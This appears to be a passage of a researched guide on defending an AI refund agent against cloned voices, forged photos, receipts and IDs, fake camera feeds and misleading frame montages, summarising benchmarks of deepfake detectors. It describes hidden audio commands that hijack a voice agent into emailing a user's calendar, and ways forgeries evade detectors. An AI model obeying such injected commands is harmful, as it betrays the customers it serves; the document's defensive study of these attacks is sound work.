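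Real calls are messier than these simulations. *RTCFake* (2026) lists noise suppression, echo cancellation, compression and lost data packets among the things that alter speech on popular calling platforms, often together. It provides 600 hours of speech sent through such platforms, so developers can train on audio closer to that of real calls. *SENTRY* (2026) points out that by the time someone analyzes a recording, the call is over and the money may be gone. It proposes a detector that runs during the call and also uses irregularities in when data packets arrive.

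Evidence on the voice checks banks use is thinner. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got past the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account with a clone made from five minutes of his speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that independent security auditors have since beaten operational banking systems with easily available cloning tools. These cases show that deployed checks can fail, but not how often, so they can't be compared with the laboratory rates of 43% to 83%. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, the fraud adviser Jim Mortensen expects fraudsters to keep matching each improvement in detection.

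### Calling back

If a caller who sounds like the manager tells the refund agent to waive a limit, the agent can hang up and call the manager at the number in the staff directory. A cloned voice alone isn't enough to get past this check, because the call goes to the manager's own phone. The attacker would have to answer that phone, divert its calls or change the directory beforehand.

The call-back number has to come from the shop's own records, never from the caller. In the rebuilt refund agent, ordinary code can look up the number and place the call, so a hijacked model can't choose a different one. A request to change a phone number also needs its own check, preferably with a message to the old number and a waiting period. Otherwise an attacker can change the number first and then pass the call-back.

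The case for call-backs rests mainly on this reasoning, not on trials. *Deepfake Attack* (2026), a blog post from the face-recognition company CaraComp, reports that banks are adding call-backs, in-app confirmations, delays and second approvers for large transfers. This is evidence that banks use these measures, not that they work. The post presents them as a response to a €95 million loss at the Italian bank Fideuram, which it blames on a cloned-voice call. McConvey's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (2026) also reports AI impersonation at Fideuram, but its headline refers to messaging, so it is unclear what part a cloned voice played.

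### Adding a second factor

A second factor is proof of identity besides the voice, such as a PIN or an approval in an app on the customer's registered phone. Hong and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. Suppose a clone passes the voice check 83% of the time and the attacker can defeat the second factor 5% of the time. If the two are independent, about 4% of attacks get past both. With the second factor alone, 5% would succeed, so it provides nearly all the protection.

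The fallback for people who fail the voice check matters just as much. According to the 2025 survey, a voice system that locks out a genuine user usually falls back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with staff. An attacker who knows the answers to the security questions can fail the voice check on purpose, which reduces the shop's security to that of the fallback.

A second factor at the start of a call also doesn't stop hidden commands, because the command arrives after the genuine customer has approved the login, in a session the agent already trusts. To prevent both harms, the app has to ask the customer to approve the action itself and show its details, for example "Send your calendar to this address?" A customer who only wanted a meeting summary then has a reason to refuse, provided she reads the question.

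AudioHijack offers some indirect evidence that asking the user for confirmation helps. In one test, the attacker tried to make three models read the user's calendar and then email it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. Voxtral-Mini itself decided whether to ask, and the attack still often succeeded. If ordinary code required the confirmation, a hijacked model could not skip it.

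### Limiting what a voice can authorise

*Voice Agents: From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "commitment boundary", the point at which an agent's provisional understanding of a request becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that is ready to run. Newer voice agents can start preparing an action before the speaker has finished, so they can easily cross this boundary too early. Xu and colleagues treat authorisation as a separate step, so an agent that has understood a request perfectly must still establish whether it may carry it out.

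The lamp shop could let any caller ask about opening hours, and let a caller with an order number open a refund claim, with any payment going to the original card. A new delivery address, a different card or a waived limit would need approval in the app or a call-back. A perfect clone of the customer's voice would then gain an attacker very little, because money could only go back to the customer. The same rules limit a command played in the background, because they apply to the proposed action regardless of which voice the agent heard. Restrictions on tool calls also held up comparatively well in the text-based tests with adapting attackers, though those tests did not cover voice agents.

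The limits must also apply to the employee who takes over a doubtful call. SENTRY cites an experiment in which listeners recognised AI callers only about 70% of the time, and people who often used AI tools did no better than people who had never used them. In a large listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), participants who gave their own IT skills the top rating scored only about four percentage points higher than everyone else. An employee who hears what sounds like the manager asking for an exception should therefore have to phone the manager back, as the agent would.

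## Benchmarks of image and video deepfake detectors

If the refund customer's picture arrives without a signature or a watermark, the shop can still run it through a deepfake detector, a program that estimates from the content whether AI made or altered the picture. Developers often report near-perfect scores for these programs, but many of these programs do little better than guessing on pictures that people have actually used to deceive others.

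### What detectors look for

Most detectors are neural networks trained on labelled genuine and fake pictures, and much of what they learn is too fine for people to see. Many image generators, for example, first produce a small grid of values and then enlarge it. Suppose a generator doubles a row of $N$ values by placing a zero after each one and then smoothing the result. Before the smoothing, the frequencies in the new row are

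$$Y[k]=X[k \bmod N],\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the Fourier transforms of the old and new rows. The new row therefore contains the old row's frequency pattern twice. Smoothing weakens the second copy but may not remove it, which leaves a faint, regular texture unlike the one a camera leaves. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, cite earlier frequency studies that found such traces in many generators. Noise can be another clue, because a camera sensor adds fine noise to the entire picture and a generated patch may be too smooth.

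In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report that their detector, made by the company BitMind, separated genuine pictures almost perfectly from the output of every generator that works on a compressed version of the picture and decodes it at the end. But its AUC was 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. They suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step. These traces can't be the full explanation, since the detector also caught pictures from some generators that have no such step.

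Video detectors can also look for inconsistencies over time, such as a mouth that drifts out of step with the face, but these seem to add little to the evidence in individual frames. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort webcam videos into genuine footage and three kinds of fake. It was right 91.1% of the time when it judged single frames and averaged the results. Adding a second network that read the frames in order raised this to 94.1%. Accuracy was only 65.0% when the second network instead received features from an ordinary face-recognition model trained only on real faces.

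A developer can also ask a general multimodal model whether a picture is fake, and the model can use general knowledge to answer. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. Kimi-K3 flagged it as fake, citing irregular letters and flames and the fact that the sign had survived the fire. GPT-5.6-sol accepted it as real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

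### Deepfake-Eval-2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 1,975 images and some audio that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from 88 websites. The team then ran open-source detectors on it without further training. The table compares each detector's AUC on the data its designers had used with its AUC on the new collection.

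| Detector | Medium | Designers' test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report an average AUC loss of 50% for video and 45% for images, although the three video detectors in the table lost about 41%. These percentages understate the decline in performance because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector that loses half of a near-perfect AUC has lost almost all its ability to tell fakes from genuine items.

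The best commercial tools did better, correctly classifying 82% of images and 78% of videos. None reached 90%, the level Chandra and colleagues thought achievable because their trained labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. Much of the commercial advantage may come from newer training data. After the team trained GenConViT on part of the collection, it classified 75% of the rest correctly, only three points below the best commercial video tool.

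The collection is harder than a random sample of the internet, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. It also contains only pictures and videos with realistic faces. Even after the extra training, detectors were about 35% less accurate on videos where something other than a face had been altered. That is a concern for a lamp shop, because most of the forgeries it receives won't show a face.

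### WildAIGC-Bench

Yu and colleagues released a newer test in October 2026. They used news stories, fact-checks and social media posts to find 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures, most of them presented as photographic evidence for a claim, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each label, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. The team used no detector to choose the pictures, to avoid favouring fakes that detectors already catch.

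One benchmark covers 24 detectors of three kinds. Visual detectors are trained classifiers that output a score. Forensic specialists are multimodal models trained to spot forgeries, and they often explain their verdicts. General multimodal models received only the picture and a prompt asking for a verdict and a short reason.

| Detector | Fakes caught | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
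| **General models, mean of 8** | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| **Forensic specialists, mean of 6** | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| **Visual detectors, mean of 10** | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
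| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |

FakeVLM detected the most fakes but also flagged about half of the genuine photographs as fake. Gemini had the highest balanced accuracy but missed 40% of the fakes.

General models lead here partly because they can use information around the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the fakes both as the full post that circulated and cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered the general models' average catch rate by 12.8 percentage points and raised the visual detectors' by 5.0. The general models' catch rate fell by 44.8 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and the text making the claim. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the general models' training data may also have included some of these pictures or fact-checks about them.

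A photo of a customer's broken lamp has no public history, so the general models' lead would probably shrink. The false alarm rates may not carry over either, because most of the genuine photographs came from credited press or archive sources, not customers' phones.

Small edits were especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues had originals for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs most of the detectors accepted both versions. One pair comes from a Chinese news report about a photograph that was submitted as proof that somebody had cleared a fire hazard, but had been edited to remove two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors classified both versions correctly. The painted crack is also a small change to a real photograph that decides whether the claim succeeds.

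Combining detectors that use different methods helps less than one might expect. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every visual detector missed, and B-Free caught 79 fakes that Gemini missed. But when Yu and colleagues paired visual detectors with general models and flagged a picture if either did, only 35 of the 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone. In the other pairs, extra false alarms cancelled out or outweighed the gain.

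### Commercial tools

Deshmukh and colleagues named the commercial products they tested, whereas Deepfake-Eval-2024 kept its commercial results anonymous. Their benchmark, VendorBench-100, contains 79 fake and 21 genuine pictures. They chose difficult fakes, including face swaps, frames from generated videos and phone photos with small AI edits. They compared five commercial tools, seven general models and 24 open-source detectors, all at a threshold of 0.5.

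| Commercial tool | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 85.7% | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 90.5% | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 100% | 0.923 |
| Hive | 30.4% | 100% | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 100% | 0.702 |

TruthScan and Hive rank fakes above genuine pictures about as well as Reality Defender does, but at this threshold they missed about two thirds of the fakes. A shop could probably catch many more by lowering the threshold, but it would need its own labelled photos to choose the new value. Among the general models, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the same share of fakes as TruthScan and also accepted every genuine picture. Its low catch rate fits Anthropic's advice not to rely on Claude to detect fakes.

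Accuracy is a poor measure here too, because 79% of the pictures are fake. One general model, GLM-5.2, flagged all 21 genuine pictures as fake and still scored 71% accuracy. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only when a tool does well on both genuine and fake pictures, and is zero for one that always gives the same answer.

The gap between the top two tools and the others is large enough to take seriously, but the individual percentages are rough. A tool that wrongly flags 13% of genuine pictures in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 21 in this set. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the set as a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in the field. Of the 100 pictures, 78 are tiny, at most 256 pixels on their longer side.

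### Age, compression and shortcuts

A detector trained on last year's fakes has not been trained on the traces this year's generators leave. Richings and colleagues measured the effect on DeepSpeak, a dataset of real and fake webcam videos. They trained a detector on version 1.1 and tested it on version 2.0, which dates from April 2025 and uses different people and newer generation methods. AUC fell from 99.7% to 90.2%, but the share of fakes caught at the detector's threshold fell much more, from 98.7% to 64.2%.

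Some of the loss comes from unfamiliar footage rather than better generation. A detector trained on the newer version also did worse on the older one, where it wrongly flagged about 24% of the genuine videos. Richings and colleagues found that old detectors are still useful to retrain from when the new examples show only a few dozen people. With about 100 people or more, starting from a general image model worked better.

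Ordinary file handling also destroys evidence. Shrinking a picture by half discards its highest frequencies, which include the second copy of the pattern that enlargement left behind. Miyachi and Uys report that on a benchmark of face swaps from the identity-checking company Sumsub, shrinking the pictures to 128 pixels lowered their own detector's AUC from 0.936 to 0.799. The AUC of an older detector, SBI, fell from 0.857 to 0.361, which means it usually rated a genuine face as more suspicious than a fake one. Standard JPEG compression did less damage to both, and a third detector improved. A shop should still run its detector on the file the customer uploaded, before its website compresses it.

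Deliberate changes do more harm. An attacker with no access to the BitMind detector lowered its AUC from 0.969 to 0.695 at the strongest setting tested, using alterations optimised on seven other detectors.

Detectors may also score well on benchmarks by learning shortcuts. If every real image in a dataset is a compressed JPEG and no fake is, a network can score perfectly by recognising compression. Deshmukh and colleagues cite research that found this kind of flaw in existing datasets.

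Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, looked for a related problem using V-JEPA2, a general video model not trained to detect fakes. They left its weights unchanged, averaged its internal activity on each video into a single list of numbers, and trained only a linear probe, like the one in ARGUS, on these lists. The training data were genuine videos and fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. On a benchmark with 31 generators, the classifier reached an average AUC of 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best specialised detector. On a benchmark of face videos, a similar classifier reached 79.7%, behind the best specialised detector's 83.0% but ahead of the seven others listed.

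To find out why some generators' fakes were harder to detect than others, the team used the general model's features to measure the distance from each generator's output to the genuine training material and to the training fakes. Output closer to the training fakes tended to be easier to detect. A benchmark can therefore add many new generators without becoming much harder if their output is close to the training fakes.

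Pagon and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of the medium. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a general model's features could include real traces of generation, and the classifier did transfer to generators it wasn't trained on. But the experiment casts doubt on the idea that a high score proves a detector has learned something specifically forensic. Results on WildAIGC-Bench add to that doubt. PE-518, a general image model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned to classify fakes, averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight other benchmarks but 60.6% on WildAIGC-Bench, which they created.

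### Detectors that keep learning

The obvious way to keep detectors from becoming outdated is to keep retraining them. BitMind does this through an ongoing competition. Some participants earn rewards for generating fakes that fool the current detectors, and others for submitting better detectors. The company builds date-stamped versions of its product from the winning entries.

Miyachi and Uys, who work at BitMind, tested three successive versions of the image detector on pictures from recent generators. AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. For video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The later versions had been trained on other output from these generators, so the result measures how much performance retraining recovers, not how well a detector works on generators it wasn't trained on.

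They also tested the April version on fakes that competition participants made more than two months later. It caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos. This is better evidence of lasting performance, but the fakes came from the same competition that supplied the training data. The test also included no genuine images or videos, so it didn't measure the false alarm rate.

On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly above the best commercial results of 0.90 and 0.79. Those commercial tools dated from December 2024, so BitMind had more than a year longer to develop its detector. BitMind reports that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that an independent audit of public detection tools, including theirs, found low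 catch rates.

In their tests on pictures where AI had filled in only one region, as with the painted crack, the detector often scored the fakes above real pictures, with AUCs around 0.98. But at the default threshold it caught only about half of them, because the genuine part of the picture lowers the score. A lower threshold would catch more of these edits but also flag more honest customers.

### What an alarm is worth

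Suppose the shop receives 10,000 photos, of which 200 are forged, and uses a detector that performs like the average general model in WildAIGC-Bench. The detector catches 51.9% of the forged photos, or about 104. It also flags 5.6% of the 9,800 genuine photos, or about 545. Of the 649 photos it flags, 16% are forged.

Bayes' rule shows where that figure comes from:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{fake}\mid\text{alarm}]}{\Pr[\text{genuine}\mid\text{alarm}]}=\frac{\Pr[\text{fake}]}{\Pr[\text{genuine}]}\times\frac{\text{share of fakes caught}}{\text{false alarm rate}}.$$

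The last fraction is about 9.3 for this detector, so an alarm raises the odds that a photo is fake from 1:49 to about 9.3:49. With Gemini's rates, the fraction is about 38, and 44% of alarms would be right. Changing which photos the shop checks can matter even more. If it runs the average detector only on claims that already look odd, and 20% of those are forged, 70% of the alarms are right.

An agent that refused every flagged claim would therefore refuse about five honest customers for each fraudster it stopped. It should treat a flag as a reason to get more evidence, such as the lamp itself or a second photo from an angle the agent chooses. An extra photo takes an honest customer a minute, while a wrong refusal leaves them without a refund for the lamp and may drive them away.

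The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. The other 96 forgeries are among the 9,351 photos that passed, so passing lowers the chance of forgery only from 2% to 1%. The clean watermark scan in the earlier example had a similarly small effect. The usual spending caps should therefore apply whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

### Live video and fake cameras

A shop that doubts a photo can ask for live video, and banks use live video to check who is opening an account. An attacker can cheat such a check with a presentation attack, which means holding a printed face, a screen or a mask in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds video straight into the system. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which the attacker uses software that imitates a camera to play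 a prepared video or swap their face for someone else's in real time.

The standard defence is a liveness test, which checks for signs of a living person such as blinking, movement and depth. An active test requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test requires no action. Both can catch a printed photo. A live face swap is harder to detect because a real person controls it and can blink or turn on request.

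The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial liveness products against presentation attacks. In one round, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the results of the next round, released in March 2026, again varied widely.

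Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that one of the 18 systems in that round accepted no attacks. A system that rejected everyone would also accept no attacks, so buyers also need to know how often a system rejects genuine users. Paravision (2026) states that its product was the only one of the 12 passive systems to meet all the department's thresholds. These results don't measure how well a product detects a fake camera feed.

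Standards for testing injection attack detection are newer. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) is the current text of a European specification first published in 2024. Laboratories following it try injection attacks and check that legitimate users still get through. Presentation attacks are covered by an older set of ISO standards. In July 2026 the CEN specification was still the only one of its kind in use, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The testing company iBeta began offering tests against it in June, and an international standard is expected in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

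Published measurements are rare. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity-checking company Verigram built a detector that tests the camera rather than the picture. During a session, the web page requests unusual settings, such as a picture 11 pixels high or 200 frames a second, and records what the camera delivers and how quickly. In one example, a real camera took more than fifty times as long as a virtual one to apply several of the settings, presumably because hardware has to respond. The virtual camera also stopped changing its resolution partway through the test.

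The researchers trained and tested the detector on 32,812 sessions, including 2,812 attacks. Its AUC was above 0.9, but no threshold kept both error rates low. The detector rejected 14.6% of genuine users when set to miss 10% of attacks, and 68.3% when set to miss 1%. The researchers call the first setting balanced, but if 10 of every 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would catch nine of them and reject about 145 genuine users.

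The data may also have made the task easier than it should have been. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks, so the detector could have learned to recognise how cameras respond on Linux. An attacker could also evade the detector by writing software that imitates a real camera's delays. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues think this would probably take more effort than it is worth. That may be true when little is at stake, but it seems optimistic when the target is a bank account.

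The recommendation is to use the detector as one layer among several, and its error rates make that the only reasonable use. If the refund agent's video check flags a possible virtual camera, the customer may just be using software that blurs the background. The agent should offer another way to prove the claim, such as sending back the lamp.

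## Experiments on whether AI models believe forged evidence

The refund agent asks its quarantined model only whether the lamp in the customer's photo is damaged. That question gives no warning that the photo might be forged, and people often miss fakes when they have no such warning. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists examined a mixture of genuine and AI-made X-rays. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% of them noticed that the images made with ChatGPT came from AI. Once they knew that some images were fake, they correctly judged whether images in the ChatGPT set were genuine or AI-made 75% of the time. The first figure is a share of radiologists and the second a share of judgements, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the warning helped.

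Researchers usually test AI models by asking outright whether a file is fake, which warns the model that it might be. An agent working on another task without that warning may do worse than the models in these experiments.

### When a picture contradicts expectations

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied what models do when nobody tells them that a picture may be unusual. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and the model has to complete a statement about what sits there. A model that has learned to expect a parrot may answer "parrot". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers and counted it as following the image if "eagle" scored higher.

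They tested eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, mainly on about 400 such pictures per model. The image won 64% to 82% of the time, so the models overrode a perfectly clear picture in roughly a fifth to a third of cases. The researchers then added blur and noise, and fitted this equation to the results:

$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{image wins}]}{1-\Pr[\text{image wins}]}=a\log\tau-b\pi+c.$$

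Here $\tau$ measures how clear the picture is, and $\pi$ measures how strongly the model favours the expected answer when it receives no picture. Both affected answers on ten of the eleven models, independently of each other. On models tested at a fixed picture size, the strongest blur reduced how often the model followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. But clarity and expectation together explain only 3% to 10% of the variation, so the equation can't predict individual answers.

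Restoring the object in a blurred picture improved results by 10 to 35 points, but sharpening a clear picture or cropping it to the unexpected object did not help. On three models, answers also moved in the predicted direction when words added before the statement in the prompt strengthened or weakened the expectation.

For the refund agent, the customer's message could have the same effect as those added words. A model that has just read "the base arrived cracked" may be more likely to report a crack, especially in a dark or blurry photo. The shop could reduce this risk by having the model describe the lamp before it receives the message. It could also run its prompt without any photo and record how often the model still answers yes. Nobody has tested either precaution on refund claims. A prompt that tells the model to expect fraud might also make it overlook real damage.

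The study used pictures that contradict the model's expectations, but a good forgery usually confirms them. The painted crack matches what the customer wrote, so there is no conflict between the image and the text for the model to resolve.

### Asking whether a photo of damage is real

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested the kind of evidence that a shop or a small-claims court receives. They collected 200 genuine photos in ten categories, including defective products, damaged electronics, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photo, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, producing 1,200 fakes. Four models labelled every picture real, synthetic or unsure. In a parallel experiment, 136 people without forensic training judged 20 pictures each, half of them real.

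The table gives the results, with separate columns for the generators whose fakes were hardest and easiest to catch.

| Judge | Real photos accepted | All fakes caught | Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes caught | Qwen-Image-Plus fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 65.4% | 48.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 7.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32.2% | 1.5% | 95.4% |
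| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 32.4% | 1.0% | 95.0% |

People made mistakes in both directions, while the models were strongly biased towards "real". They never rejected a genuine photo, but they accepted nearly everything from the best generator, even though the prompt had told them to look for AI images. A shop should therefore take it seriously when one of these models calls a photo synthetic, but a "real" verdict is very little evidence that the photo is genuine.

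The perfect record on genuine photos may not last in practice. A model that makes no errors on 200 genuine photos could still have a long-run false alarm rate as high as about 1.5%, and the general models in WildAIGC-Bench wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine photographs on average. The fakes were also entirely AI-generated, so the results don't cover small edits such as the painted crack.

The models' stated uncertainty would be a poor way to choose which cases to send to staff. They answered "unsure" in just 9 of 5,600 responses, and all four tended to be less accurate when they reported more confidence. People, by contrast, were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time at 7.

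The four models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model would add little. The participants' errors were largely unrelated to the models', which makes a person a better second check. However, the participants rejected 36% of the genuine photos and 51% of the genuine receipts, so a shop that relied on untrained staff would wrongly accuse many customers.

### Fake receipts and altered numbers

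AI-generated receipts can look real but contain arithmetic errors. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the text of receipts and an OpenAI image model render them as photographs. The image model drew the numbers without doing the sums, so subtotals often didn't match the items above them. The researchers mixed 935 of these receipts with 300 genuine ones and asked five models to check the appearance, the arithmetic and the plausibility of the details before judging whether each receipt was genuine.

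Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Most of the receipts were fake, so flagging every receipt would score 0.86. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 2.3% of genuine receipts, but Grok 4 flagged 90.3% of them, and Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. The 30 human participants noticed visual flaws better than the models did, but their verdicts were worse than Claude's and Gemini's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic errors, which people rarely check for by eye.

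Checking the sums therefore catches careless forgeries, but a forger can correct them, and newer image models may make fewer arithmetic errors. The test also had possible shortcuts for spotting fakes, since every fake was a PNG file and every genuine receipt a JPEG, and some fakes gave their address as "Anytown, USA".

Changing one number on a genuine receipt leaves far fewer clues. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two commercial image editors to change a single number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Each edit cost about one cent and typically covered 0.9% of the image. TruFor, a general forgery detector, had an AUC of 0.751 on these files, compared with 0.96 on an older benchmark. DocTamper, a detector built for documents, scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own data. GPT-4o scored 0.509, no better than guessing. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) also reports that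 existing detectors are unreliable on AI-made and AI-edited documents, and that edits are harder to detect in digitally created documents than in photographed ones.

An arithmetic check would catch some of these edits, because if one price changes and the total doesn't, the prices no longer add up. But many of the edits changed a date, a phone number or an address, which arithmetic can't check. Wu, Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many forgeries such a check would catch.

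A company's model cannot reliably detect fake images made by the same company's generator. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 documents forged with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. When researchers asked the model about its own forgeries, it called nearly 85% of them genuine, and more detailed prompts made the results worse. People were right 50.1% of the time. Tuoi Tre News' *AI's blind spot* (2025) reports a similar failure outside the laboratory, in which a chatbot did not recognise a fake photo of a Filipino lawmaker that it had generated.

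These failures are understandable because a model normally has no record in a later conversation of a picture it made, and it can learn to generate pictures without learning to recognise their origin. If the company watermarks its pictures, its watermark detector can identify them much better than its chatbot can.

### Loan staff who received no warning

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers with experience in underwriting or loan processing and asked each to review one applicant's file. The reviewers knew the work was for research, but nobody told them the documents were forged.

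AI coding agents edited 47 real bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents, replacing the owner's identity with the identities of three invented applicants but keeping the layouts and amounts. The edits left some account and taxpayer numbers mismatched, and the researchers knowingly kept these errors.

The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the documents as clear. They identified something the edits had changed in only 14 judgements (10.6%), all involving mismatched account or taxpayer numbers.

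| Mismatch available to the reviewer | Documents reviewed | Judgements that identified an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and inconsistent backgrounds. The genuine statements had the same features, so these complaints would have counted equally against an honest applicant.

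Three reviewers are too few to estimate how well the profession does, and each received only $25 or $30 for the whole file. The study included no unaltered documents, so it doesn't measure how often a check for mismatches would flag honest people. Ren works for Scam.ai, which sells document-fraud detection, and co-wrote the studies of AI-made receipts and altered numbers. Still, the pattern is a useful warning for developers who plan to send doubtful cases to staff. Employees need time to check a document and something to compare it with.

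### Identity documents

Modern identity cards contain features that are hard to print, and image generators also reproduce them poorly. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) had public models create cards, place card templates in realistic scenes, replace portraits and add text. The layouts were often convincing, but the models smoothed out fine security patterns and distorted tiny lettering. Portraits looked like digital photos, without the texture of engraving or ink. Vinogradov concludes that these tools pose a limited threat to checks that examine such details. The study is one specialist's assessment of selected examples and gives no error rates.

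*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) surveys research on forged identity documents and also tests publicly available models on synthetic ID cards they had not encountered before. Even the best model accepted more than 25% of the fakes at settings chosen for security.

Both findings can be true, because an expert examining a sharp image may find flaws that an automated check misses, while blur or compression can hide those flaws from both the expert and the check. An agent that shrinks every upload may also erase them. Vinogradov cites advice from Singapore's financial regulator to ask for a short video of the customer tilting the card, which helps show whether a hologram changes as it should.

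Many passports and some identity cards also carry a chip with cryptographic proof that its data is genuine, which an image generator can't forge. But Das and colleagues note that chip checks need suitable readers, don't suit many remote services and can fail if an attacker relays signals from someone else's genuine card.

### Genuine pictures that tell a false story

Someone can also mislead an agent without forging anything. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected and arranged frames from real videos, usually with accurate captions, to suggest something the full video contradicts. For example, showing residents waiting and then a rescue boat leaving, without the evacuation in between, can suggest that the crew abandoned them.

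A team of AI models built these sets for 544 false claims based on 61 videos. The researchers showed the same sets to 12 other models and asked each to verify the claim, collecting five answers per case. This table gives the average share of answers in which the model accepted the false claim.

| Evidence shown | Six proprietary models | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 0.5% | 1.9% |
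| Frames sampled from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Selected and arranged frames | 61.9% | 68.7% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most resistant of the proprietary models but still accepted 48.6% of the claims. Accurate captions gave little protection. In one test with GPT-5.6-luna, 72.1% of attacks worked with pictures alone and 63.7% worked with the captioned sets.

A forgery detector can't solve this problem because all the pictures are genuine. The deception depends on what happened between them, which no file in the set records. The detector can flag a misleading set only by mistaking a genuine picture for a forgery, so a perfect detector would flag none. If a detector is equally likely to make that mistake on any genuine picture, it flags an honest person's set as often as a deceiver's set of the same size.

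Having a model check the whole set for suspicious gaps worked poorly. When Hu and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to detect malicious sets from sports videos, its AUC was 0.51 for single pictures and 0.63 for complete sequences. At the threshold used for sequences, it caught 21% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless sets.

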